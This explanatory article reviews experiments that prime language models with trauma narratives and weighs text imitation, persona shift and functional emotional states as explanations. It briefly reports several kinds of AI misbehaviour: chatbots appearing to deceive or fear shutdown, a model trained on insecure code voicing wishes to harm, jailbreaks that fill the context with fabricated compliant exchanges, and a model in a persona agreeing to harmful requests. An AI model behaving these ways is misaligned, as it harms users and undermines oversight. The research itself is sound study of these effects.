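# Anxiety priming in language models: imitation of human text, change of persona, or functional emotional state

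## What an anxiety-priming experiment on a language model is

In an anxiety-priming experiment, researchers give a language model an anxious or threatening text, called the prime, before a task and measure how its answers change. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by predicting how a given text will continue. The method comes from psychology, where researchers induce an emotion in volunteers, often with a story or a memory, to see how it affects their judgement.

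After such a prime, many models score higher on the questionnaires that clinicians use to measure anxiety in people. In some experiments, they also answer differently on later, unrelated tasks, such as a simulated shopping trip. Other researchers have replicated the questionnaire effect in other models, but its cause is still disputed.

### GPT-4 and the trauma narratives

People usually cite *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, published by Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025, as the start of this work. The researchers gave GPT-4, a model that ran ChatGPT at the time, a standard questionnaire for state anxiety. State anxiety is the anxiety a person feels at a given moment, as opposed to trait anxiety, a lasting disposition to be anxious. GPT-4 answered the questionnaire with nothing beforehand, after a traumatic narrative,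 and after a traumatic narrative followed by a mindfulness exercise.

The team used a script to send requests to the model through OpenAI's programming interface. Each request contained a standing instruction, the text for the condition (if there was one), and a single questionnaire item, in that order. A complete questionnaire therefore took twenty requests, and in the second and third conditions the script resent the whole narrative with each one.

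Each narrative was a first-person account of about 300 words. The base version described a military experience of the kind that psychologists and psychiatrists study in training. The other four described a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster and an attack by a stranger. The five relaxation exercises were about as long and drew on mindfulness texts for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Two described nature scenes, one focused on bodily sensations, one was generic, and one was written by GPT and meant to suit a chatbot.

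| Condition | Text before each item | Mean score (possible range 20–80) | Band for a person with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 30.8 | no or low anxiety (20–37) |
| Anxiety induction | trauma narrative | 67.8 | high anxiety (45–80) |
| Induction and relaxation | trauma narrative, then mindfulness exercise | 44.4 | border of moderate (38–44) and high |

Relaxation removed 23.4 of the 37 points that the narratives had added, so the score stayed above baseline. The choice of text affected the score at both stages. Among the narratives, the accident gave a mean of 61.6 and the military experience 77.2, close to the top of the scale. Among the exercises, GPT's own version brought the mean down to 35.6, inside the low-anxiety band, while the winter scene left it at 54. After the military narrative, the exercises lowered the score only to 61.6 on average, the same as the mean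 after the accident narrative without relaxation.

Any 300-word text might shift a model's answers, so Ben-Zion and colleagues ran two controls. One replaced the trauma narrative with a passage about two-chamber legislatures, which raised the anxiety score less than every narrative did. The other replaced the exercise with a passage from a vacuum-cleaner manual, which lowered the score less than every exercise did. The emotional content of the texts therefore seems to cause most of the change, though a later rerun showed that the second control is less reliable than the first.

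The team tested only a preview version of GPT-4, now an old model, between November 2023 and March 2024. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, repeated the experiment with the original materials on four newer models from different developers, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The rise after the trauma narratives and the fall after the relaxation texts appeared in all four, but the small fall that the first study found after the vacuum-cleaner manual did not. None of these four is a current flagship either, but the basic pattern is clearly not specific to one GPT-4 release.

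### The questionnaire and how a model's answer becomes a score

The questionnaire is the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI), which Charles Spielberger developed for people. It has two scales of twenty statements each. The state scale measures how respondents feel at that moment, and the trait scale measures how they generally feel. *Examining the potential of VR program Tilt Brush in reducing anxiety* describes state anxiety as a temporary reaction and trait anxiety as a disposition to find situations threatening. Ben-Zion and colleagues used the state scale and instructed GPT-4 to answer for its "current state". Typical items are "I am tense" and "I am worried".

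Each answer scores one to four points. Ten of the twenty state items describe the absence of anxiety, such as feeling calm, so their scoring is reversed, with full agreement scoring one point and full disagreement four. *The predicting factors of chronic pain among nursing students*, a clinical study that used the inventory, describes this rule. The total ranges from 20 to 80.

Because of the reversal, a respondent who picks the same option for every item scores exactly 50, with ten items at k points and ten at 5 − k. Under standard scoring, a model therefore cannot reach 67.8 by agreeing with everything or fall to 30.8 by denying everything. It has to answer the anxious and calm statements differently, and the trauma narrative has to shift its answers to the two sets in opposite directions.

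The bands in the table need more caution, because Ben-Zion and colleagues took them from a study of people receiving eye injections. The answer labels also differ a little from Spielberger's, with "somewhat" worth two points in the official version and three in the list that Ben-Zion and colleagues give. The conditions can still be compared, since GPT-4 had the same labels throughout, but calling a score of 67.8 "high anxiety" is loose even as a description of the answers. The team calls "state anxiety" a metaphor for GPT-4's outputs on the scale.

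The method for getting usable answers from a model comes from an earlier study by an overlapping group. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave twelve models a different questionnaire, the trait version of the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety (STICSA). It has 21 items, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", and four options from "almost never" to "almost always". The researchers put each item in a separate prompt with numbered options, and the model had one token (a word or part of a word) to answer with the number of an option. They discarded any answer that was not on the list.

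The order of the options can change which one a model chooses, an effect that is only mild in people. A model may also have seen the questionnaire in its training text and learned the usual answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore ran every item under all 24 orderings of the four options, and again in a rephrased version. They kept a model only if its average score varied little across the orderings and its answers to the original and rephrased items correlated above 0.5. Six of the twelve models passed, including GPT-4. Ben-Zion and colleagues also shuffled the options between runs, which accounts for some spread in their baseline scores even though they had set the model to give its most likely answer every time.

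Coda-Forno and colleagues made the prime by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write about 100 words on something that made them anxious, then placed the resulting text before each questionnaire item. All six models scored higher after the anxious texts than after neutral ones, and the study also related the strength of the prime to biased answers on a separate test. It is odd that this worked on a trait scale, because the items concern how the respondent generally feels, which in a person should not change much after one paragraph. A model's "general" disposition, as this questionnaire measures it, seems to depend heavily on the text just before the question.

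### What a prime can act on inside a model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. This is written P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ; θ), where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens so far and θ is the weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. To write a reply, the program picks a next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation. A prime adds tokens to the sequence but doesn't change θ. When GPT-4 rates the statement "I am tense", it predicts the rating in the same way, from earlier tokens that may or may not describe an ambush.

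The weights come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, including novels, forum posts, textbooks, first-person accounts of accidents and, very probably, anxiety questionnaires with their answers. In post-training, the developer trains the model further, on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, to behave as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which then answers users.

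Post-training may affect anxiety scores directly. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiment, only two of the six models, GPT-3 and Falcon-40b-instruct, had not undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training based on people's preferences between replies. Both scored well above the human sample before any priming, and the anxious prime did not raise their scores further. The other four started near or below the human average, and the prime raised all of their scores. This is weak evidence, because there are only two such models and they differ from the other four in other ways too.

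A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, and its context window is the maximum length of that text. In a chat, the context holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, and the model uses all of it to produce each new token. The weights of an ordinary deployed model do not change while people use it, so nothing passes from one conversation to the next. Schulz and Scheuber use this to separate two kinds of induced state. A state that disappears in a fresh conversation was in the context, and one that survives must be in the weights, which only further training or direct editing can change. Products that seem to remember their users save notes to a file and load them into the context at the start of a conversation.

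Anxiety priming of the kind described so far belongs wholly to the first group, because the prime acts only through text that is still in the context. In the GPT-4 study, each of the twenty questionnaire items was sent in a separate conversation, so no answer could influence a later one and no mood could build up from item to item. In the relaxation condition, the trauma narrative was still in the context, a few hundred words above the question. The 13.6-point gap between the relaxation score and the baseline therefore reflects the difference between a context that contains a trauma narrative and one that does not. Leaving the narrative out would have returned GPT-4 to baseline.

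Attention is the operation that lets earlier text influence the current prediction. As the network processes a token, it gives every earlier token in the context a weight and mixes in information from each in proportion to that weight. A word like "ambush" can therefore affect the answer to "I am tense" 300 words later.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally for each token. At each stage of processing, a token has a long list of them, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable properties of the text or the reply. Anthropic, for example, has mapped a "persona space" in several openly available models and located the Assistant within it.

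A probe measures the strength of a concept in a model's activations, typically by checking how far they lie along a direction that represents the concept. If the concept is an emotion, the direction is an emotion vector. A working probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but that information may come from the words of the text alone. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averaging fixed word vectors, without running a language model, is enough to tell emotions apart in stories on new topics, even when the writers had to avoid naming the emotion.

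Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs, and observing how its answers change. Because the input text stays the same, any difference in the answers must come from the intervention, so steering can give evidence about causes, which a probe cannot. However, researchers usually compute the vector from texts that describe or display the state in question, so the vector may still carry much of what those texts contain.

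### Three explanations of the effect

In a radio interview about his results, Marketplace's *AI chatbots mimic human anxiety, study finds* (2025), Ben-Zion said that the models have no feelings and mimic patterns in the human text they were trained on. Schulz and Scheuber found some support for imitation when they asked three of their models, all from developers other than OpenAI, to predict what a person would score after each kind of text. The models predicted the direction and approximate size of both the rise and the fall in scores. But this match does not rule out the other two explanations, and none of the three explanations depends on the model feeling anything.

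- According to the text-imitation account, the higher score is the model's prediction of how human text would go on after such a passage, and people who have just told the story of an ambush tend to describe themselves as tense.
- The persona-shift account puts the change in the speaker: the prime alters which character, or persona, the model is enacting, and that character's traits produce the anxious answers.
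- On the functional-state account the prime sets an internal variable, one that researchers might find as an emotion vector in the activations, and this variable shapes behaviour across many tasks in the way an emotion would.

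## Explanation one: the model continues anxious human text

The text-imitation account explains priming by regularities in human writing. Someone who has just described an ambush in the first person usually goes on to report fear rather than calm. A frightened narrator may also judge strangers more harshly than a relaxed one. A model pretrained to predict such writing learns which continuations commonly follow which passages. On this account, a priming effect is the difference between what the model predicts human text would contain after an anxious passage and what it predicts after a neutral passage or none.

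Imitation here requires the model to combine what it learned about frightened narrators with what it learned about questionnaires, rather than just copy, because hardly any document can contain a 300-word combat narrative followed directly by "I am tense" with four numbered options. The explanation also covers answers that have nothing to do with feelings. If frightened people write differently about strangers or money, an anxious prime should move the model's answers on those subjects in the same direction. The prime should have no effect on subjects that frightened and calm people write about in the same way.

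### The account as a formula

The account has a compact mathematical form:

P(answer | prime, task) = Σ_z P(answer | z, task) × P(z | prime)

Here z is a kind of writer or document, such as a soldier's memoir or a legal textbook, and the sum runs over all kinds. P(z | prime) is the probability of each kind given the prime, and P(answer | z, task) is the probability that a writer of that kind gives the answer. The prime affects the result only by changing the probability of each kind.

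The short formula is an approximation. In the exact expression, both factors depend on both the prime and the task. The short form assumes that once the kind of writer, z, is known, the prime's exact words add nothing to the prediction of the answer, and that the task gives no clue to the kind of writer. Neither assumption is strictly true. A narrator who has mentioned trembling hands will probably agree with a statement about trembling, whatever kind of narrator it is, and a clinical questionnaire suggests that the writer is a patient even when no story comes before it.

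By Bayes' rule, the odds of one kind of writer against another after the prime equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the first kind was to write that passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two kinds of writer, frightened and calm, and that without a prime the model assigns them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If a frightened writer is 36 times more likely than a calm one to produce the ambush narrative, the odds of a frightened writer rise from 1:9 to 36:9, or 4:1, which is a probability of 0.8.

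| Item and answer (invented numbers) | Frightened writer | Calm writer | Model without prime | Model after prime | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am tense": agrees | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.76 | +0.49 |
| A story leaves open which of two men stole a bicycle: names the foreigner | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.176 | +0.084 |
| 17 + 26: answers 43 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

For the first item, the figure after the prime is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76. With two kinds of writer, the change equals the shift in the probability of the frightened writer, here 0.7, multiplied by the difference between the two writers' answers. The same shift therefore has a large effect on the questionnaire, a small one on the biased answer and none on the arithmetic problem.

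The formula also reproduces the partial recovery that Ben-Zion and colleagues found after relaxation texts. If a calm writer is eight times as likely as a frightened one to continue the narrative with a mindfulness exercise, the odds that the writer is frightened fall from 4:1 to 1:2. Agreement with "I am tense" then falls from 0.76 to 0.43. It stays above the unprimed 0.27 because the ambush is still evidence of a frightened writer.

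The measured effect also depends on how a model picks its answer. In that study, GPT-4 always gave its most likely answer. Under the same setting, the invented model would switch from disagreeing with "I am tense" to agreeing. Its answer to the bicycle story would not change, because naming the foreigner, though almost twice as probable as before, would still be far from the most likely answer. An experimenter could then see a large effect on the questionnaire and none on behaviour, even though the same shift produced both results.

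### Checking the formula against forecasts

If researchers can choose z and its probabilities after seeing the data, they can fit this formula to almost any result. The account is testable only if someone independently estimates what people would write after the prime. Schulz and Scheuber collected forecasts of human scores, which provide such an estimate without using z.

Schulz and Scheuber took the forecasts from other developers' models because a copy of GPT-4 shares GPT-4's weights, so its agreement might only be the same network answering a differently worded question. A model from another company shares little with GPT-4 beyond the public literature. The forecasts got the overall rise and fall right but did not reproduce the scores for each condition. In the new runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast. They treat that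 gap as a starting point for examining the model's internals, not as evidence of an emotional state.

They also point to another group's experiment, in which a mindfulness text more than halved the emotion ratings of models that had not first been put into an emotional state. A treatment should have had little to relieve in those models. The text-imitation account easily explains the drop, since a passage about slow breathing makes calm ratings probable whatever came before it.

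### Role play and simulators

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds set out a version of this idea for chatbots in general in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (*Nature*, November 2023). Their examples are chatbots that seem to deceive users or fear being shut down, but the reasoning also applies to anxiety. A developer places a hidden script describing a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the most plausible continuation is what such a character would say. The conversation then extends that description or overrides parts of it. Stories about love triangles are common, so a user who supplies the right cues gets replies in the voice of a rejected lover. A trauma narrative could cue a frightened speaker in the same way.

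Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot has a distribution over many possible characters, which narrows as the conversation proceeds, so they consider the image of an actor who has studied one part misleading. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot makes each answer fit the earlier ones without having settled on anything. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

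P(z | prime) in the formula is such a distribution, so when each questionnaire item goes into a separate conversation, as in the GPT-4 study, the twenty answers need not come from the same writer. The total score is then closer to an average over possible writers than to one writer's self-report.

Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the characters exist as representations inside the network, because they want a vocabulary for describing behaviour. They also restrict their argument to base models, which have had pretraining but no reinforcement learning, and consider it unclear how such further training would change their picture. GPT-4 and nearly all the other models in the anxiety experiments have had post-training, so the framework does not apply to them without an extra argument.

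The term "simulator" comes from an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong in September 2022. The essay compares a model trained only on prediction to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens but have no aims, even though some of the things they govern, such as animals, do. In the same way, the network assigns probabilities to continuations, and the moods and goals belong to the characters in the text. On this view, it is confused to ask whether the model is anxious without distinguishing the network from the character.

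The essay also separates how well a model predicts text from how well its characters reason. A very good predictor of a confused writer will predict the confusion, so a biased answer after an anxious prime could be an accurate prediction of a biased writer, with the model's abilities intact. The essay leaves open how post-training changes this, and what a model should infer when a text fits many different writers, as a 300-word prime normally does.

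### Acting an emotion on request

The mixture formula requires models to know how people in different emotional states write. Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025) tested this in *AI with Emotions*, using a standard psychological map of emotion with two axes, valence (from displeasure to pleasure) and arousal (from sleepy to activated), each running from −1 to 1. They picked twelve evenly spaced points on a circle around the centre. For each point, they told a model to play a character in that state, described only by the two numbers, and to answer ten open questions such as "How do you define happiness?" Nine models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Cohere each gave 120 short answers.

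A separate program, trained on emotion labels for Reddit comments, then classified each answer. Ishikawa and Yoshino placed its labels on the same map and compared the requested emotion with the detected one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean ranged from 0.147 for GPT-3.5 turbo to 0.542 for GPT-4, and all nine models scored above the baseline of 0.061. The classifier itself reached only 0.680 on comments with known emotion labels, so its errors probably account for part of the models' shortfall.

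A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an error of about 60 degrees, which Ishikawa and Yoshino note is too coarse to distinguish anger from embarrassment. It could hardly distinguish anxiety from nearby emotions on the map either. Still, the best models clearly shifted their writing towards the requested region when given only a pair of numbers. The map was already familiar to them, since the researchers had first asked each model to explain it. Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes dropped the role and answered that it was only a language model, but this did not lower its similarity score.

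The experiment shows that models can act out an emotion on request, which makes the first factor of the formula, P(answer | z, task), plausible. All nine models are now old, but there is no obvious reason why newer ones should be worse at this. A trauma narrative contains no such request, and the experiment does not show whether a model would also take on a role in response to one. Ishikawa and Yoshino also did not test the models on any later task where a difference might have appeared.

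### The argument from parsimony

If models can produce anxious text on request, it is tempting to conclude that nothing else happens when they produce it after a prime. The argument runs as follows:

1. In human text, anxious answers tend to follow anxious passages.
2. Pretraining teaches a model the regularities of human text.
3. These two facts are enough to produce the priming effects that researchers observe.
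4. An internal state that works like an emotion would be something over and above these two facts.
5. Where a simpler explanation is enough, there is no reason to add to it.

The conclusion is that priming experiments give no reason to believe in such a state.

There is little doubt that people who write about an ambush report being tense, but there is less evidence that they also judge strangers more harshly in writing. Supporting that second claim would require comparing how anxious and calm people write about strangers, rather than relying on the common belief that fear makes people suspicious. After pretraining, the models also went through post-training, which can change how probable each kind of writer is before any prime appears. Schulz and Scheuber's forecasts support the claim that imitation is enough, at least for the two main questionnaire effects, but they are less accurate on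 the details.

Preferring the simpler explanation is sound when several explanations fit the same evidence, but experimental results that distinguish between them should override that preference.

The weakest step in this explanation is the claim that an emotion-like state would be an addition to prediction. Training rewards prediction, and such a state would be part of how the network predicts. Similarly, a chess program trained only to win can still represent the safety of its king. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make this case for emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. A frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so representing the person's emotional state probably helps a model predict what comes next. The researchers found such representations,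 called emotion vectors, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changing them changed what the model wrote.

A rough count shows why a network might come to work this way. With 1,000 kinds of passage and 1,000 kinds of question, a network that learned separately how each passage affects each question would need a million associations. If it first sorted passages into ten kinds of writer, it would need ten numbers for each passage and ten for each question, or 20,000. These numbers are again invented, and training isn't guaranteed to find the smaller solution. But the count reverses the appeal to simplicity, because the simplest network that predicts anxious writers well may be one that computes something like z.

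In the discussion of the LessWrong essay, a critic made the related point that predicting a behaviour can be harder than producing it. A person can multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that has to predict the primes must factor the product, which is far harder. Predicting what a frightened person will write is a milder case, because the model has to infer from the text that the writer is frightened.

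This objection means the argument cannot rule out an emotion-like state, but it does not show that one exists. A network could represent the narrator's fear and use it only to predict the narrator's next sentences, with no effect on a sum or a shopping decision. An item like "I am tense" may not require even that, since averages of fixed word vectors are enough to tell emotions apart in stories, as the first section mentioned. The parsimony argument still supports a more modest claim, that anyone who proposes an emotion-like state has to produce a result that predicting the anxious writer well would not also produce.

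### When the model has read the study

So far, z has stood for anxious people. The training text also contains psychology textbooks and papers that report what anxious people do, so a model could reproduce a finding because it has read about it. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), a study of 21 models and four widely used questionnaires, models accurately recalled the items, knew how the scoring worked and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. The study used only English versions. There is little reason to think that models are less familiar with the anxiety inventories.

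In terms of the formula, one value of z is now "report of a psychology experiment", and the answers in such text are the published results. This is still text imitation, but if a model scores as anxious people do because it was trained on reports of how they score, the match with human data is not independent confirmation of anything.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate such effects from general tendencies, using classic experiments that are certain to appear in models' training data. In one of these, Solomon Asch's conformity study, participants judged which of three lines matched a reference line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants went along with the group. Bose had five scripted participants give a wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model replied. The instructions called the task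 a replication of the Asch experiment in some runs and a routine group task in others. He also replaced the lines with an invented task of the same structure, matching strings of symbols, to reduce the overlap with published descriptions.

gpt-oss-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, followed the group in none of the 120 trials with lines when the instructions did not mention Asch, and in 83.3 per cent when they named the experiment. With the invented symbols, it followed the group in 39.2 per cent of trials when the experiment was named and in none when it was not. In some replies, the model gave the right answer and then wrote that it would follow the group's consensus instead. Two models from Meta's Llama family almost never followed the group, whether or not the experiment was named.

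The 83.3 per cent is far above the human rate of about 37 per cent that Bose used for comparison, so the model was not repeating a remembered statistic. It was closer to imitating the textbook participant and exaggerating his conformity. Bose is cautious about the cause, because the name alone may work as an instruction to conform, and he has not yet tested instructions that name the wrong experiment. His other results show that reading about an effect is not enough to produce it. The sunk-cost effect, people's habit of continuing a failing project because of what they have already spent, is just as famous, but gpt-oss-120B never showed it.

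The textbook version of the Asch task had no effect until someone named it, so a familiar set-up does not automatically make a model reproduce the known result. GPT-4's anxiety score rose even though nobody told it that it was in an anxiety-induction study, which suggests that it was imitating ordinary frightened narrators more than recalling the research literature. However, the items of a clinical inventory may be recognisable enough to have the same effect as naming the study. Coda-Forno and colleagues rephrased the items, which helps to rule out memorised answers, but a rephrased anxiety questionnaire is still easy to recognise.

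A cleaner test would use a published finding that later failed to replicate in people. If anxious people do not behave as the paper reported, a model that reproduces the reported effect probably learned it from the paper. Newer models are also harder to test because their training text may include the studies of anxious language models. Schulz and Scheuber asked their four models whether they knew the GPT-4 study, and all four said no. This is a weak check because models do not reliably report what was in their training text. Schulz and Scheuber recommend including at least one forecasting model from before the study's publication where possible.

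A rat that has received inescapable shocks may later fail to escape even when it can. It has never read a description of learned helplessness, so it cannot be imitating one. Schulz and Scheuber therefore favour experiments that induce a state through events, such as tools that fail whatever the machine does, without any text that names or describes the state. This only reduces the problem, because a record of failed attempts is also text, and human writing includes many accounts of people whose tools keep breaking. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or induced a comparable state in one, and none had ruled out extrapolation from training text.

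## Explanation two: the prompt changes which character answers

The text-imitation account treats the prime and the answer as parts of one document, but a chat has two speakers. The user sends the trauma narrative, and the model normally replies as the Assistant, the calm, competent character it learned to play in post-training. According to the persona-shift account, a long emotional prime can move the model towards another character, perhaps a frightened narrator or a companion caught up in the user's distress. The model then shows all of that character's traits, even in answers unrelated to the prime.

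### One anxious answer or several changes at once

Suppose a model reads a first-person account of a car crash and is then asked how it feels about driving home. If it answers that it is nervous, text imitation is enough to explain the answer.

Now suppose the next requests are to check a sum, reply to a customer's complaint and assess a prospective tenant. The model gets the sum right but adds that the answer may be wrong, apologises to the customer for something that was not the company's fault, and suggests that the tenant may be hiding something. The crash is irrelevant to all three tasks. A character who is unsure, apologetic and suspicious would produce all three changes.

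If the changes have a common source, they should tend to occur in the same conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the prime a model enacts the Assistant in 70 per cent of conversations and a frightened character in the other 30. The Assistant apologises needlessly in 10 per cent of its conversations and distrusts the tenant in 20 per cent. The frightened character apologises needlessly in 60 per cent and distrusts the tenant in 70 per cent. Overall, the model apologises needlessly in 25 per cent of conversations and distrusts the tenant in 35 per cent. If the two changes were unrelated, they would coincide in about 9 per cent of conversations, but with two characters they coincide in 14 per cent.

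The text-imitation account's mixture formula gives the same 14 per cent if one kind of writer produces both answers, so a cluster of changes alone cannot distinguish text imitation from a persona shift. The persona-shift account adds a fixed starting point, the Assistant, and the claim that researchers can measure how far a model has moved from it.

Most anxiety experiments could not detect such coincidences. When each question goes into a separate conversation, as in the GPT-4 study, researchers can compare only averages. Putting all the tasks into one conversation creates a different problem, because a model that has apologised once has that apology in its context when it writes the next answer and may continue in the same tone.

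### Post-training as the selection of a persona

This account is based on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. In its formal version, pretraining gives a model a probability distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful, some rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, raising the probability of the versions that would have given its reply and lowering the probability of the others. The model still has a distribution after post-training, and the text of each conversation narrows or shifts it further.

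Marks and colleagues take most of their evidence from training. Models trained to write insecure code when asked for simple programs go on to express a wish to harm people, although the training examples never mention harm. On the persona selection model, someone who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training raises the probability of a malicious Assistant. If the same examples include a request for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider change does not appear. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds may answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and give the number of American states as 38. Here a narrow habit brought the rest of a character with it, and the persona-shift account predicts that an anxious prime will have the same kind of effect.

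A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Some attacks on chatbots fill the context with invented exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests, and the model then agrees to a real one. According to Marks and colleagues, this happens because the invented exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

A trauma narrative is much weaker evidence about the Assistant's character than the invented exchanges, which show how the Assistant itself behaves. The narrative shows only how the user feels, so a model that kept the two speakers strictly apart would get little information about the Assistant from it. The persona explanation therefore requires either that the model confuses the speakers or that the Assistant changes when talking to a distressed user. Measurements of models' activations during emotional conversations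 give some support for the second possibility.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Their examples include malice, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. To find a vector, researchers start from a description of the trait in words. They have the model answer questions under instructions that call for the trait and under instructions that call for its opposite. They then average the activations in each group of answers and subtract one average from the other:

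v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, describes using the result to steer a model towards or away from the trait and to probe its activations for the trait.

Researchers can read the probe at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, and a high reading there predicts more of the trait in the answer. This is useful for priming experiments because the reading cannot be a by-product of the answer's wording. Sofroniew and colleagues tested emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a small set of prompts. They found that readings at the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

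An experimenter could therefore build vectors for low confidence, apology and suspicion, and check whether an anxious prime raises activation along all of them before the model answers. However, these vectors may detect commands better than the influence of a story, because they are built from contrasting instructions that explicitly request the trait, and a trauma narrative contains no such request.

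Some evidence suggests that strengthening one trait inside a model can change several behaviours at once. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reports that strengthening a model's feature for neuroticism, the personality trait of being prone to worry and emotional instability, lowered its scores on confidence, anger management, responsibility, rule-following and information processing, while its more creative output improved slightly. These changes resemble the cluster in the tenant example, but the researchers altered the model's internals directly, and a prime may not have the same effect.

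### The Assistant's place among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole characters. They drew up five instructions for each of 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. In every role, three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether each answer was in character. The researchers then averaged each model's activations for every role it had managed to play, which gave them a map of characters for that model.

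The main direction along which the characters on each map differ was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between any two of them. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators lie towards one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits towards the other. When the models answered without a role, as the Assistant, they were almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme characters. On the next nine directions, the Assistant was somewhere in the middle.

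Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a model's average activations when it answers as its default self, minus the average across all the characters it played fully. A model's position on this axis measures how close it is to the Assistant, and steering the activations along the axis confirms that this position affects behaviour. When Qwen is told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answers that Alibaba developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

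The axis is also somewhat related to anxiety. When the researchers mapped traits instead of roles, "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious" were at the Assistant's end and "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other. They also steered two base models towards the Assistant and had them complete the sentence "I would describe myself as". Gemma used words such as "anxious" and "impatient" less often. Llama showed no such change, but became less likely to call itself creative or curious. Moving away from the Assistant may therefore make some models more anxious and have little effect on anxiety in others.

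### What moves a model away and what brings it back

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had a stronger model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The three target models stayed close to the Assistant when the conversation was about coding or writing. They moved away from it when the user was working through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressing them about the nature of AI. The pattern was the same whichever of three models played the user.

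The researchers then tested how well the content of a user's message predicted the model's position in the next reply. It explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depends mostly on the latest message. The most distant replies often came after users demanded that the model describe its own experience or confided something painful, such as how badly their hands had shaken in a pottery class. A first-person account of an ambush is a more extreme version of such a confidence.

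Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept models near the Assistant or brought them back to it. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing an information broker who arranged insider trading. It moved back toward the Assistant as the user asked for ordinary explanations about investing. By the end, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, though it had agreed to every earlier harmful request.

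Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, came closer to anxiety with a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. They wrote 7,500 messages in which users expressed 25 emotions, and looked for components of the activations that distinguish the Assistant from characters in role play and stories. One component is active in nearly all the samples from three of the four invented characters, but in only 4.3 per cent of the Assistant's. When it is active in the Assistant, the replies may contain stage directions and theatrical language. This happened most often when users expressed stress (23 per cent) or anger (16.2 per cent), and more often than usual when they expressed fear or anxiety. It was also more common when the emotion concerned the user (2.6 per cent on average) than when it concerned a third person (0.8 per cent).

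These figures show that distress in a user's message can push a model out of its usual role, as the account requires, but usually doesn't, at least in this model and with short messages. Danilov and colleagues found that the change came gradually over several turns in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Gemma switched at once. An anxiety experiment with a single prompt could therefore miss the effect in one model and find it in another.

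### What the account predicts for anxious primes

If a prime changes the character, correlated traits should change together. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that anxious texts affected both questionnaire scores and answers on a test of bias, but two measures are too few to identify a character. No published experiment appears to have given a standard anxiety prime and then measured a broad set of traits.

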